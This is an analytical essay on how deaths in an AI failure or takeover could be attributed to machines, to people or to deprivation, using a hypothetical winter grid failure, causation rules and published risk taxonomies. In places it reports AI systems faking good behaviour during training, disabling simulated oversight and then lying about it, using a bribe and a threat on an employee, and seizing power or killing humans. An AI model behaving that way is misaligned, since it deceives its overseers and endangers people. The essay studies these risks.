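# How much harm machines and humans would each do if AI failed or took over

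## What the question asks, and four ways an AI catastrophe can kill

An AI catastrophe is an event in which the failure, misuse or uncontrolled behaviour of artificial intelligence kills or injures a very large number of people. Most writing on the subject is about how likely such an event is. A separate question is who or what would kill people: AI systems themselves, other people, or hunger, cold and disease after essential services stop. Many authors describe one of these causes, but no published study appears to estimate the share of deaths from each.

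### A grid failure in winter

In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs the power grid of a cold region with several million inhabitants. Minute by minute, it sets which power stations run, which lines carry the load and which districts lose power when supply falls short. In January, a faulty software update corrupts its sensor readings. The system disconnects healthy lines because it mistakes them for overloaded ones, not because it has some aim of its own. Engineers need two weeks to get the grid back under manual control.

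On the second day it restores power to a line while a repair crew is working on it, killing two of them. Later it orders a technician to open a gas valve. He opens it, as he has many times before, and the gas explodes under a block of flats. On the ninth day two men quarrel over the last diesel at a filling station and one shoots the other. Other people die throughout this time, including an old woman with hypothermia in her kitchen, a man whose dialysis clinic has closed, and a family asleep beside a charcoal grill they carried indoors for warmth.

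Four terms cover these deaths. *Machine-inflicted harm* is harm in which an AI system performs the last controlled act, as when the grid controller sent current through the crew's line. It also includes cases where an AI system takes away the land, air or water that people need to live, which matters little in a blackout but a great deal in some other scenarios. *Harm through people* is harm in which a person performs the last act at an AI system's direction, under its persuasion or with its help. That person may be innocent, like the technician at the valve, or guilty, like a terrorist who gets an AI system's help with a pathogen. *Induced conflict* means people killing people for their own reasons in a war or unrest that AI set off or made worse, as with the man at the filling station, whom nobody told to shoot. *Deprivation deaths* are deaths from hunger, disease, exposure or lack of care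 after supplies and services fail, with no act of killing. They also include the deaths of the family beside the grill, who were trying to replace the heating they had lost.

The quiet part of the story has a close precedent in the winter storm that overwhelmed the Texas power grid in February 2021 and left millions of people without electricity, many of them for days. Insurance Journal (2022) gave the state health department's final count as 246 deaths: 161 from cold, 25 from existing illnesses that got worse, 22 on icy roads, 19 from carbon monoxide, 10 in fires and 9 from falls. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*, the illness group included people who lost dialysis or oxygen treatment and people whose medical devices froze. AI played no part, and some of the dead, certainly some of those on the roads, might have died even if the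 power had stayed on.

Those six categories account for all 246 deaths, and none of them is violence, but the count could have missed violent deaths. Texas DSHS (2021) explained that health department staff searched death certificates for words about the storm, then for causes they would expect in one, such as hypothermia, fire and carbon monoxide. They also followed up reports from the media and response partners. Staff could have missed a shooting over a generator unless somebody had already linked it to the storm. The total may also be too low. The Texas Tribune (2022) cited a BuzzFeed report from May 2021 that put the true toll at probably four or five times the official count, which was then 151.

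### Why deprivation is not violence

Describing the aftermath of a blackout as "humans harming each other after scarcity" mixes deaths that someone inflicts with deaths that nobody inflicts. Suppose an AI system, and not a storm, had brought down the Texas grid. An analyst who had to attribute every death to either machines or humans might have attributed all 246 to humans, though the state's count lists no case of one person killing another. The resulting human share of 100 percent would not measure how people behave in a blackout.

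The remedies differ too. A battery for an oxygen machine, a heated public hall or a carbon monoxide alarm could save people in a winter blackout but wouldn't stop a gunfight, and extra police do little for a man without dialysis. We also need evidence to tell whether shortages lead to violence, so the wording of the question shouldn't assume that they do.

The usual classifications do not help much here, because they sort dangers by source. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources: malicious use, competitive races that push companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey guided by more than 100 experts, use three: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Those lists make sense for deciding what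 to regulate, but a single source can produce every kind of death, as the grid failure did, and people can freeze to death after a malicious attack or an accident.

### Failure, misalignment and takeover

An *AI failure* happens when an AI system that people depend on stops working or acts wrongly, without seeking power. The grid controller is an example. This is also commonly called a "malfunction", though Bengio and colleagues use that word more broadly to include loss of control over AI.

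A *misaligned* system pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong aim and pursued it competently. Misalignment can also start from a goal that only approximates what the developers want. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

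Researchers do not agree on what "misaligned" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out several definitions, including "Takeover Avoidance", under which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. That definition focuses on large-scale danger. Under the broader definition used here, a system can be misaligned but harmless, like the agent that missed its coin.

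An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. This definition follows Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which excludes cases where another human group controls the systems, or where the systems gained power by paying or trading with people in deals they largely honour. So a general who conquers a country with obedient AI has not caused an AI takeover, however many people die.

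*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) separates takeover from misalignment. Its title uses the common shorthand for a guess at the probability of an AI doomsday. The paper considers three events in sequence: transformative AI arrives (probability p₁), it then takes over (p₂), and its goals then turn out to conflict with human flourishing (p₃). The probability of all three is p₁ × p₂ × p₃, so if each were arbitrarily set at one half, the result would be one eighth. In this scheme a takeover can be benign, which the Redwood definition rules out. The bad outcome requires only a powerful machine with different goals, not a hostile or conscious one.

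### Malfunction, sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

A plain malfunction has no plan behind it. On 9 November 1965 a protective relay near Niagara Falls disconnected a power line that may not have been in danger, because someone had set the relay's threshold too low. The load shifted to other lines, their relays tripped in turn, and within seconds the fault was spreading across Ontario and the north-eastern United States. About 30 million people lost power, some of them for thirteen hours, although the relay had done exactly what its setting required (Centrum.cz, *Jediné špatně nastavené relé připravilo o elektřinu 30 milionů lidí*). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats AI mistakes as more manageable than misuse or misalignment. It argues that ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work because there is no adversary, and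 that severe harm is significantly less likely. The harm could still be large. Love (2016), in *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a malfunction in which the machine's own act kills. An AI controls the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War when a reactor melts down and the grid briefly collapses. The system infers a Soviet attack, and when the President orders it to stand down, it takes his shaky voice as a sign of coercion and launches.

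A blackout involving AI could come from an attack rather than a software fault, though houses would get just as cold either way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in November 2026 of an AI-enabled attack that browns out a power grid, according to EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026).

A sudden takeover, by contrast, would show no early signs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) outlines how it could happen. AI systems come to outsmart people, and their combined thinking power far exceeds humanity's. Many of them pursue goals, and where those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may prefer a world under their own control. A clever enough system could fake good behaviour during training and afterwards in order to gain power later. The grid would run flawlessly until the AI used it as a weapon. Bengio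 and colleagues say a takeover would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity, with energy grids among the critical settings. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems were not capable enough and that experts disagreed widely about the future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* repeated that judgement in September, but added that AI agents had recently acted "autonomously and maliciously" in ways that resembled the feared scenario.

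Humans could lose influence gradually, without an attack or a specific date on which they lost it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes AI displacing people step by step from the economy and other large systems. Economic power brings influence over policy, which brings more economic power, until people can no longer command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes. Bengio and colleagues call a closely related case passive loss of control, in which society relies so heavily on AI for decisions that human control weakens. In the invented region, officials might let the grid controller choose which districts lose power in a shortage, and twenty years later nobody might have the skill or authority to overrule it. Any deaths would probably result from neglect more often than from attack.

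People might also survive. Axios notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society to others, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control will not always end in extinction. If everyone survived under the rule of machines, life could be dreadful, but there would be no deaths to attribute to either machines or people. The question here is mainly about deaths and injuries, and lasting loss of control is relevant where it changes who gets hurt and how.

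### Two popular positions

One camp holds that the machine itself is the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, traces the camp's main argument in the words of twelve speakers. In this argument, AI systems become vastly more capable than people and pursue goals that are not aligned with human welfare. Whatever those goals are, staying in operation and acquiring resources help to reach them. Most possible goals have no place for humans, so the system displaces humanity. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Axios, wrote of the technology that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." The argument is weakest at the step from indifference to death. Redwood Research accepts that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people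 alive would end up killing them, but points out that sparing them would take very little of its resources, so even a faint motive might be enough.

The other camp holds that people remain the main danger and that machines only give them the means or occasion to do harm. "If the machines ever come for us," Love writes, other humans will probably have sent them. He also worries that people will fail to look after one another as machines take over whole classes of work. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* gives a reason to doubt that machines would act on their own account. It argues that humans connect intelligence with dominance because they evolved as violent social primates. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence serves whatever goals people set.

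That argument works well against a machine that craves power, but less well against one that finds power useful. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains, power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them without an instinct to dominate. Some laboratory evidence bears on this, though it settles little. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. A defender of the second position can fairly reply that a person wrote the instruction.

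People who worry about misaligned AI and people who worry about human misuse of AI may both be right. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. A misaligned AGI may take over, while an aligned one gives whoever controls it so much power that, plausibly, no human can be trusted with it. Solving misalignment could therefore make the problem of misuse worse.

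Some of the disagreement is also about who to blame for the same events. In Love's nuclear story, a machine fires the missiles against the President's orders, but Love still blames the end of humanity on human incompetence. Someone who looks only at the final act would blame the machine for all the deaths.

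## Deciding whether a human or a machine caused a death

Love and a reader who looks only at the final act could agree on every fact of the nuclear story and still disagree about who ended the world, because they use different rules for assigning causes. Lawyers, philosophers and game theorists have long worked on such rules, mostly for cases with a few causes and a single injury. In a large disaster, the same deaths can appear to be caused by machines, by people or by nobody, depending on which of five rules we apply.

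### A thousand deaths, counted five ways

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winter grid failure killed 1,000 people. Equipment run by the AI controller killed 50 of them, including repair crews on lines it switched back on. People killed another 100 during looting. The other 850 died of cold or lack of medical care, and all of them would have lived if the region had prepared heated halls, spare batteries for medical devices and generators for its clinics.

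Under the *last-act rule*, a death counts against whoever or whatever performed the final act. Machines killed 50 people and humans killed 100. No human or machine performed a final act against the other 850, so their deaths stay unassigned. A coroner can often supply all the information this rule needs, but the rule ignores the reasons behind the act.

The *starting-event rule* attributes every death in a chain of events to whatever started the chain. The controller's failure started this one, so under the rule machines caused all 1,000 deaths, including that of the man shot over diesel at the filling station. No court would accept that the gunman caused none of them.

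The law takes a position between these two, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, legal philosophers at Oxford, described in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that people looking for the cause of a harm trace the chain of events back until they reach either a free, deliberate and informed human act meant to do harm, or a freak coincidence. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If an ordinary breeze fans the flames, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, which lawyers call an intervening act, the second man caused it.

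On this account, the killers caused the 100 killings because they chose to kill. Cold weather is not a deliberate act, so the 850 deaths trace back to the failed controller, and perhaps to whoever released the faulty update. The requirement that the act be informed also matters when AI gives people orders. The technician at the gas valve performed the last human act, but it did not break the causal chain because he did not know about the danger.

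The *intent rule* attributes a death to whoever meant to kill, if anyone did. People intentionally caused 100 deaths. Neither the controller nor the officials who neglected the heated halls meant to kill anyone, so the other 900 deaths were unintended.

The *but-for rule* counts a death against every cause without which it would not have happened. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, credit David Hume with first identifying causation with this kind of dependence. If the controller had worked, nobody in the example would have died, so machines are responsible for 1,000 deaths under this rule. If people had prepared for the winter and not killed each other, 950 of the dead would have lived, so people are responsible for 950. The two figures add up to 1,950, although only 1,000 people died, because 950 of the deaths needed both causes and are counted twice. One newspaper could therefore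 correctly report that AI caused 1,000 deaths while another correctly reported that people caused 950.

The *Shapley split* removes the double counting. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing what several players earn together in a game. To use it on deaths, an analyst introduces the causes one at a time, notes how many deaths each one adds when it arrives, repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For a cause *i* among *n* causes, the share is

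share of *i* = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other causes, |S| is the number of causes in the group, and v(S) is the number of deaths if only those causes are present.

The controller's failure alone, in a well-prepared and peaceful region, kills 50 people. The human causes alone kill nobody, because without a blackout there is nothing to prepare for and no looting. Together they kill 1,000. If the failure is counted first, it adds 50 deaths and the human causes add 950. If the human causes are counted first, they add none and the failure adds 1,000. Averaging the two orders gives 525 deaths for machines and 475 for people. The machines' share is the 50 deaths that needed no human contribution plus half of the other 950.

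| Rule | Machines | People | Nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last act | 50 | 100 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Starting event | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Intent | 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| But-for | 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 1,950 |
| Shapley split | 525 | 475 | 0 | 1,000 |

The share of deaths attributed to machines ranges from none to all on the same facts, depending on the rule used to assign each death to a cause. A share quoted without that rule leaves out most of the information.

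### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for rule is known to miss the actual cause of a harm when something else would have caused the same harm anyway. Suppose a storm was going to tear down the same power lines an hour after the controller disconnected them. The 850 would still have gone cold, so the but-for count against the controller for those deaths is zero, even though the controller cut them off. Halpern and Pearl discuss a legal example with the same structure, in which fire A burns down a house that fire B would have burned down shortly afterwards. Juries still regard fire A as the actual cause.

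Their repair is to test for dependence under altered circumstances. An analyst first builds a model, meaning a list of variables (whether the controller fails, whether the storm hits, whether the houses lose power) with an equation for how each depends on the others. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. Both the event and the outcome happened.
2. Some change to the other variables would make the outcome depend on the event, and making that change would not interfere with the process that really produced the outcome.
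3. The description of the event contains nothing superfluous. "Lighting a match and sneezing" fails as the cause of a fire.

In the storm example, the analyst imagines that the storm misses the region. The deaths would then depend on the controller, so the controller counts as a cause. The storm doesn't count as a cause because the lines were already dead when it arrived.

Researchers haven't settled on one version of this test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) distinguishes the original, updated and modified definitions. Under the modified definition, the analyst may hold other variables only at their actual values, and things that people ordinarily call causes are often parts of a larger cause. Lawyers have a rival test, the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions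 sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with the structural definition.

These tests give a yes-or-no answer, but Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, also give each cause a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of her six supporters is decisive, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

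These degrees can add up to more than one, so they aren't shares. The degrees of the six decisive voters add up to 6, and those of the eleven voters in the unanimous vote add up to 11/6. A Shapley split among the candidate's supporters would give each of them 1/6 of the narrow victory and 1/11 of the unanimous one, and the shares would add up to one in each case.

Halpern and Pearl's example of two arsonists makes the difference clearer. Each man drops a match in a dry forest. In one scenario the forest burns down only if both matches fall, and in the other either match is enough. Under the but-for rule, both men count as causes in the first scenario and neither does in the second. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each man a responsibility of 1 in the first scenario and 1/2 in the second. The Shapley split gives each man half the responsibility in both.

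The Shapley split therefore doesn't show whether stopping one man would save the forest. It would if the fire needs both matches, but not if either match is enough. The 950 deaths in the grid example are like the fire that needs both matches, because either a working controller or preparation and restraint would have prevented all of them. With the storm on its way, 850 of those deaths are like the fire that needs only one match, because better software alone would not have prevented them.

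*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility. Groups played a triangle-counting game, and participants judged how responsible each member was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted those judgements more accurately than a simple but-for test or a model that used only how far off each player's count was. A counting game is very different from a catastrophe, and a rule that matches intuition isn't necessarily correct. But the results suggest that people hold someone less responsible when other causes would have produced the same result, which neither the but-for rule nor the last-act rule allows for.

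### What the analyst leaves in the background

Every count also depends on which variables the analyst includes in the model before applying the rule. Halpern and Pearl point out that a wood fire needs oxygen, but oxygen can be a cause in their framework only if the analyst includes it as a variable that the model explains. Most analysts would leave it out, though someone studying fires on Mount Everest might not. Two closely related models can therefore give different answers about whether one event caused another. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength because people can then argue about which model describes the world better, as they already do in court.

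In the grid example, the human share depends heavily on whether the region's lack of preparation counts as a cause or a background condition. Someone who sees unheated public halls as a background condition, like oxygen, will leave them out. The but-for count against people then drops from 950 to 100. The Shapley split changes from 525 for machines and 475 for people to 950 and 50, since only the looting deaths still need a human contribution.

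The machines' share can shrink just as easily. Suppose the analyst adds a third cause, the company that released the faulty update, because the controller would have worked if the company hadn't released it. The 50 equipment deaths are now split equally between the controller and the company. The other 950 are split equally among the controller, the company, and the people who looted or failed to prepare. The controller is assigned about 342 deaths and the human causes about 658. The but-for count against people rises to all 1,000 deaths.

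Habit probably affects which cause people name more than logic does. Halpern describes a refinement of the definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical, because this influence is well known. In a city that opens heated halls every winter, a locked hall would stand out as a cause of death, but where there has never been such a hall, most people would name the blackout.

### The rules inside published classifications

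Several published classifications of AI risk assign risks or scenarios to humans or machines, and each relies on some rule for doing so.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories. The first is unintentional killing. The other four are killings intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals and by AI itself. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches. They present the accompanying stories as possibilities to avoid and do not estimate how likely each one is.

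Critch and Tsimerman use the intent rule, combined with much of the starting-event rule. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a person who sets out to murder one victim and also kills bystanders has murdered them all. If a state means to kill some of its enemies and the war kills almost everyone, they classify all the deaths as intentional killing by states.

The label "intentional killing by AI" can cover deaths that people directly caused. In one story with that label, a social media AI uses a bribe and a veiled threat to get an employee to copy a more general system for it, and the two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Between a few percent and half of humanity sides with them. A world war between the people who accept the new rulers and those who reject them kills a large part of the population, and the machines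 later harvest the survivors as raw material. AI killed everyone if the deaths are classified by intent, but if they are classified by who acted last, many of the war deaths were presumably caused by people.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers collected from published frameworks, is closer to ordinary speech. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, describe an edition with 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They label each risk by the entity whose decision or action causes it, by whether the result was intended, and by whether it arises before or after the system goes into use. Of the 1,480 risks with enough detail for them to code, they attribute 42 percent to AI and 38 percent to humans. The other 21 percent arise from interaction between the two or have no clear cause. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding, and the paper's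 discussion gives the human figure as 37.)

Those figures count entries in the literature, so they don't measure how much harm machines and humans would do. A sentence about offensive chatbot replies in one framework counts as much as a sentence about an engineered pandemic. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, breaks the entries down by subject. Exposure to toxic content makes up 8 percent of them and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 5 percent, but this doesn't mean that toxic content kills more people than weapons do. Slattery and colleagues say that the database does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

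According to the earlier version, the coders recorded risks as the original sources presented them, without interpretation. They also didn't apply their own rule to chains of events, and the label doesn't specify whether the first or the last decision in a chain counts. If one author describes a blackout as an AI failure and another describes it as a failure to maintain backup systems, the same deaths can enter the database once under AI and once under humans.

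The nearly even split has been stable because most of the entries have stayed the same. The earlier version had 1,612 risks, with 41 percent under AI, 39 percent under humans and 20 percent under other. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) records the addition of nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in December 2025, too few to move the percentages far.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. This is a reasonable way to match remedies to causes, but it would be a poor way to divide a safety budget, because a category with 42 percent of the entries might contain almost all of the expected deaths or almost none. Slattery and colleagues also say they have not formally tested whether outside users would assign the labels consistently.

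Counting real incidents doesn't solve the problem. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, uses a similar set of labels but allows only "AI system" or "human" as the entity, and gives each incident a single causal label. If a machine electrocuted a repair crew and a man shot his neighbour during the same blackout, the whole incident would have to be labelled either "AI system" or "human".

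The results also depend on which incidents are counted. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51 percent of reported incidents are labeled "intentional", compared with 35 percent of the risks in the 2026 Repository. The most common type of system in the tracker generates deepfake videos, and 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Reporters write about scams because they happen every week. A rare event that could kill millions would add almost nothing to such a count until it happened.

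*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates *entity* from *order*, two of its seven dimensions that a single label would combine. The entity can be humans, AI, or a combination, with many degrees of machine autonomy in between. A first-order effect follows from the AI system's development or use, and a second-order effect is an unintended consequence of an earlier effect. In Chin's example, automation causes mass unemployment, which leads to political instability and the breakdown of society.

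Chin applies the dimensions to six risks. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as human-caused and first-order, because a person uses a capable model to do direct harm. Sudden loss of control, which Chin treats as another name for AI takeover, is AI-caused and first-order. Geopolitical conflict over the AI race is the only risk Chin rates as second-order, and Chin lists the entity responsible for it as variable.

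With two dimensions, the looting deaths can be classed as human in entity and second-order in effect, which records both the gunman and the blackout. The 50 equipment deaths are AI and first-order. The 850 freezing deaths are harder to place. They are second-order if the power cut counts as the first effect, but Chin rates cyberattacks as first-order even though the harm may come through damaged infrastructure or broken supply chains. For gradual loss of control, Chin describes the order as variable in the text but lists it as first-order in the summary table. The number of steps in a chain depends on how finely someone describes it, so the boundary between first-order and second-order will often be a matter of judgement.

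### Drones under orders and solar panels on farmland

The rules are harder to apply to two of Critch and Tsimerman's stories than to a blackout. In the first, governments replace soldiers with many millions of drones. People initially command the drones, but AI systems manage large fleets so much better that almost all control passes to them. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the software, and any breach triggers an automatic attack. A counterattack then crosses another red line and triggers a further attack. Calling off the drones is difficult and would make a leader look weak. The fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead, and a dying nation's machines can keep fighting without it.

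Machines did nearly all the killing if we go by the last act, but states did it if we go by intent, which is how Critch and Tsimerman classify the story. A government that programs a machine to "destroy whatever crosses this line" intends some deaths, and under the doctrine of transferred intent it counts as intending the others too. Hart and Honoré's account would probably also attribute the deaths to states, because an automatic response, like the breeze in their bracken example, is not a free and informed human act that would break the chain of causation.

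Under the last-act count, deaths counted against people in the early years, when an operator pressed the button, and against machines once software took over the firing, even though the same government gave the orders. The machine share can therefore rise from almost nothing to almost everything because the military changed its equipment, without any machine ever disobeying. That is acceptable for describing how people die, but it would be absurd in a war crimes trial.

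The starting-event rule gives no clear answer. The chain might begin with the first drone to cross a border, the leader who tightened the red line, or the decision years earlier to automate the army. Under the but-for rule, the states and the machines both count as causes of every death, provided that human soldiers would have stopped before killing almost everyone. The Shapley split depends on how many parties the analyst lists. If the analyst lists the two rival governments and the automation as three necessary causes, machines get a third of the deaths, but they get half if the analyst counts the governments as one party, "people".

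The second story contains no war, and Critch and Tsimerman classify it as unintentional. Robots take over most work and gain legal rights in more and more places, until they are the main producers and consumers in the world economy. In region after region, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, and food runs short. People protest, but they no longer have the money or the votes to change anything. Most of those who remain starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy.

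The intent rule attributes these starvation deaths to nobody. That may accurately describe everyone's state of mind, but it is a strange explanation to give someone who has lost their food supply to solar panels. Using one label for all the deaths also hides some that look intentional, even though the larger process was not aimed at killing people. In the story, a few people try to regain political control by force, and machines destroy them as pests.

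The last-act rule depends on what counts as an act. When machine-run industry expands onto land that people need for food, the resulting deaths count as machine-inflicted harm, because an AI system converted the land competently and under its own control. A narrower reading would group these deaths with the 850 who died in the cold, since nobody performs a final act against a starving person, but a grid failure is a service breaking down. The term "machine-inflicted" fits less well if human landowners order the conversion because it pays better, since the machines are then carrying out a human decision.

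People would remain but-for causes in either case. In the story, they allow robots to hold legal rights, elect politicians who promise to follow an AI's advice, and later let AI systems run for office. Without those decisions, the farmland might have stayed planted with wheat. A count based on the starting event could go back even further, to the businesses that first let language models handle their letters, but going back that far would hardly help establish who killed anyone.

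### Blame, forecasting and prevention

The best starting point for assigning blame is what each person intended and knew, together with Hart and Honoré's idea of intervening acts. The people who killed during the looting are to blame for their 100 victims. Blame is harder to assign to the company and the officials, who didn't want anyone to die.

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility for a death from blame for it. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of the men knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Blame is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting, so each man has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a doctor whose drug kills a patient caused the death, but perhaps deserves no blame if he had no idea of the danger. Chockler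 and Halpern add that in legal arguments, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know.

Suppose the company's engineers believed the update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal grid failure, but ordinary winter testing would have shown that the chance was 1 in 5. If the update would be decisive in any such failure, their degree of blame is 0.001 based on what they believed and 0.2 based on what they should have believed. The case against them therefore rests on the testing they didn't do. The formula doesn't give a moral verdict, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. It could also be applied to an AI system that assigns probabilities to outcomes, but it can't settle whether blaming a machine makes sense.

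Forecasters need categories that don't overlap and that somebody could check afterwards. A last-act count works well if it has a separate column for deaths without a killing act. The categories of machine-inflicted harm, harm through people, induced conflict and deprivation deaths refine this count by splitting killings by people into two columns. They also match what forecasters have to predict, since deaths from cold depend on heating, while shooting deaths depend on weapons and policing. But the right comparison for forecasting the size of the whole disaster is the but-for one, between the world with the AI failure and the world without it.

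The but-for rule is the most useful for prevention because it counts the lives a specific measure could save. In the grid example, a reliable controller saves 1,000 people, preparation for the cold saves 850, and stopping the looting deaths saves 100. These benefits overlap, so a government that pays for both the controller and the heated halls saves 1,000 people, not 1,850. The second measure is still worth having in case the first fails. The Shapley figure of 475 for people doesn't match the number of lives any available measure would save, and is better suited to dividing a compensation bill.

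In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue for a similar separation of steps. They treat the initial failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any chance to recover as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. Blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that path, but they warn that other paths may lead to the same outcome. The storm is one of those paths. The heated halls would have saved all 850 people, but a perfect controller would have saved none of them, because the storm would have brought down the lines an hour after the blackout anyway.

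## Harm that machines inflict directly

In the hypothetical winter blackout, equipment run by the AI controller killed 50 of the 1,000 people who died. A common argument about takeover instead has machines doing almost all the killing. It holds that an AI that had seized effectively all power could kill anyone, and that nobody would be left to restrain it. The AI would also have a reason to kill, because people occupy resources it could use and might one day threaten it. If all of this is true, the share of deaths caused by humans shrinks towards zero. But an AI could hold power and still depend on human workers, or have a reason to kill and a stronger reason not to. An AI that isn't yet all-powerful would also have to account for armed resistance.

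Machines can inflict harm without malice. A self-driving car does so when it runs over a cyclist, and one of the most discussed routes to human extinction involves no attack.

### Why an AI might kill

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2025 notes on takeover, gives three reasons why people might die. One is that killing helps an AI win or keep power. He expects this to matter most for weaker systems. An AI with only a slight advantage may struggle to secure victory while billions of possible opponents are alive, but an overwhelmingly strong one could take control with few deaths. Failed attempts can also kill people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass death. But an AI that needs human allies for a while has a reason to limit the deaths.

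In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than policing them indefinitely. A reader replied that assigning even several superintelligent guards to every human would use almost none of a superintelligent civilisation's resources.

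Greenblatt's next reason is industrial expansion. Machines that build as fast as they can might boil the oceans with waste heat or consume the biosphere for energy and materials. Soares points out that an AI could take the energy in forests and animals as well as the energy in the sun. If it enclosed the sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher replying to Soares beneath the essay, finds it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate as a by-product. Any resulting deaths from heat or hunger would still count as machine-inflicted, like the starvation in the story of solar panels on farmland.

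The remaining reason an AI might kill people is that it wants them dead. Humans feature heavily in the material and feedback that developers use to train AI, so a badly trained system could end up with strange preferences about them in particular. Greenblatt considers this unlikely and expects it to account for a small part of the deaths. His definition of death also includes altering people's minds without their consent so drastically that they become very different people, so some of the people he counts as dead would still be physically alive.

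### What it would cost to leave people alive

An AI would give up little by keeping people alive, which weakens the argument from industrial expansion. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that expects to spread through the universe would lose well under one billionth of its eventual resources to that delay, so even a very faint wish to keep people alive could be enough for it to spare them.

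Christiano makes a similar estimate, between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on causes such as protecting the environment or honouring gods that many of them doubt exist.

Even if an AI spared people, their lives might not be pleasant. An AI with only a slight interest in human survival might put people in a shelter and boil the oceans. Preserving the Earth itself would take more resources, though Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

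Sparing people would take little from an AI only if the deaths would otherwise come from its industrial expansion. In a war for control, the AI could lose everything by leaving its enemy alive, so a faint preference for human survival would hardly matter. That preference would also matter little if the AI actively wanted people dead.

Greenblatt also lists cases where the argument fails even for industry. An AI might care so much about the next month that the delay would be a serious loss to it. Rival AIs might be racing to expand, so that none could slow down for the sake of people without falling behind. Or an AI might have a slight wish to save people but never act on it, much as large human organisations neglect their cheapest and least important aims.

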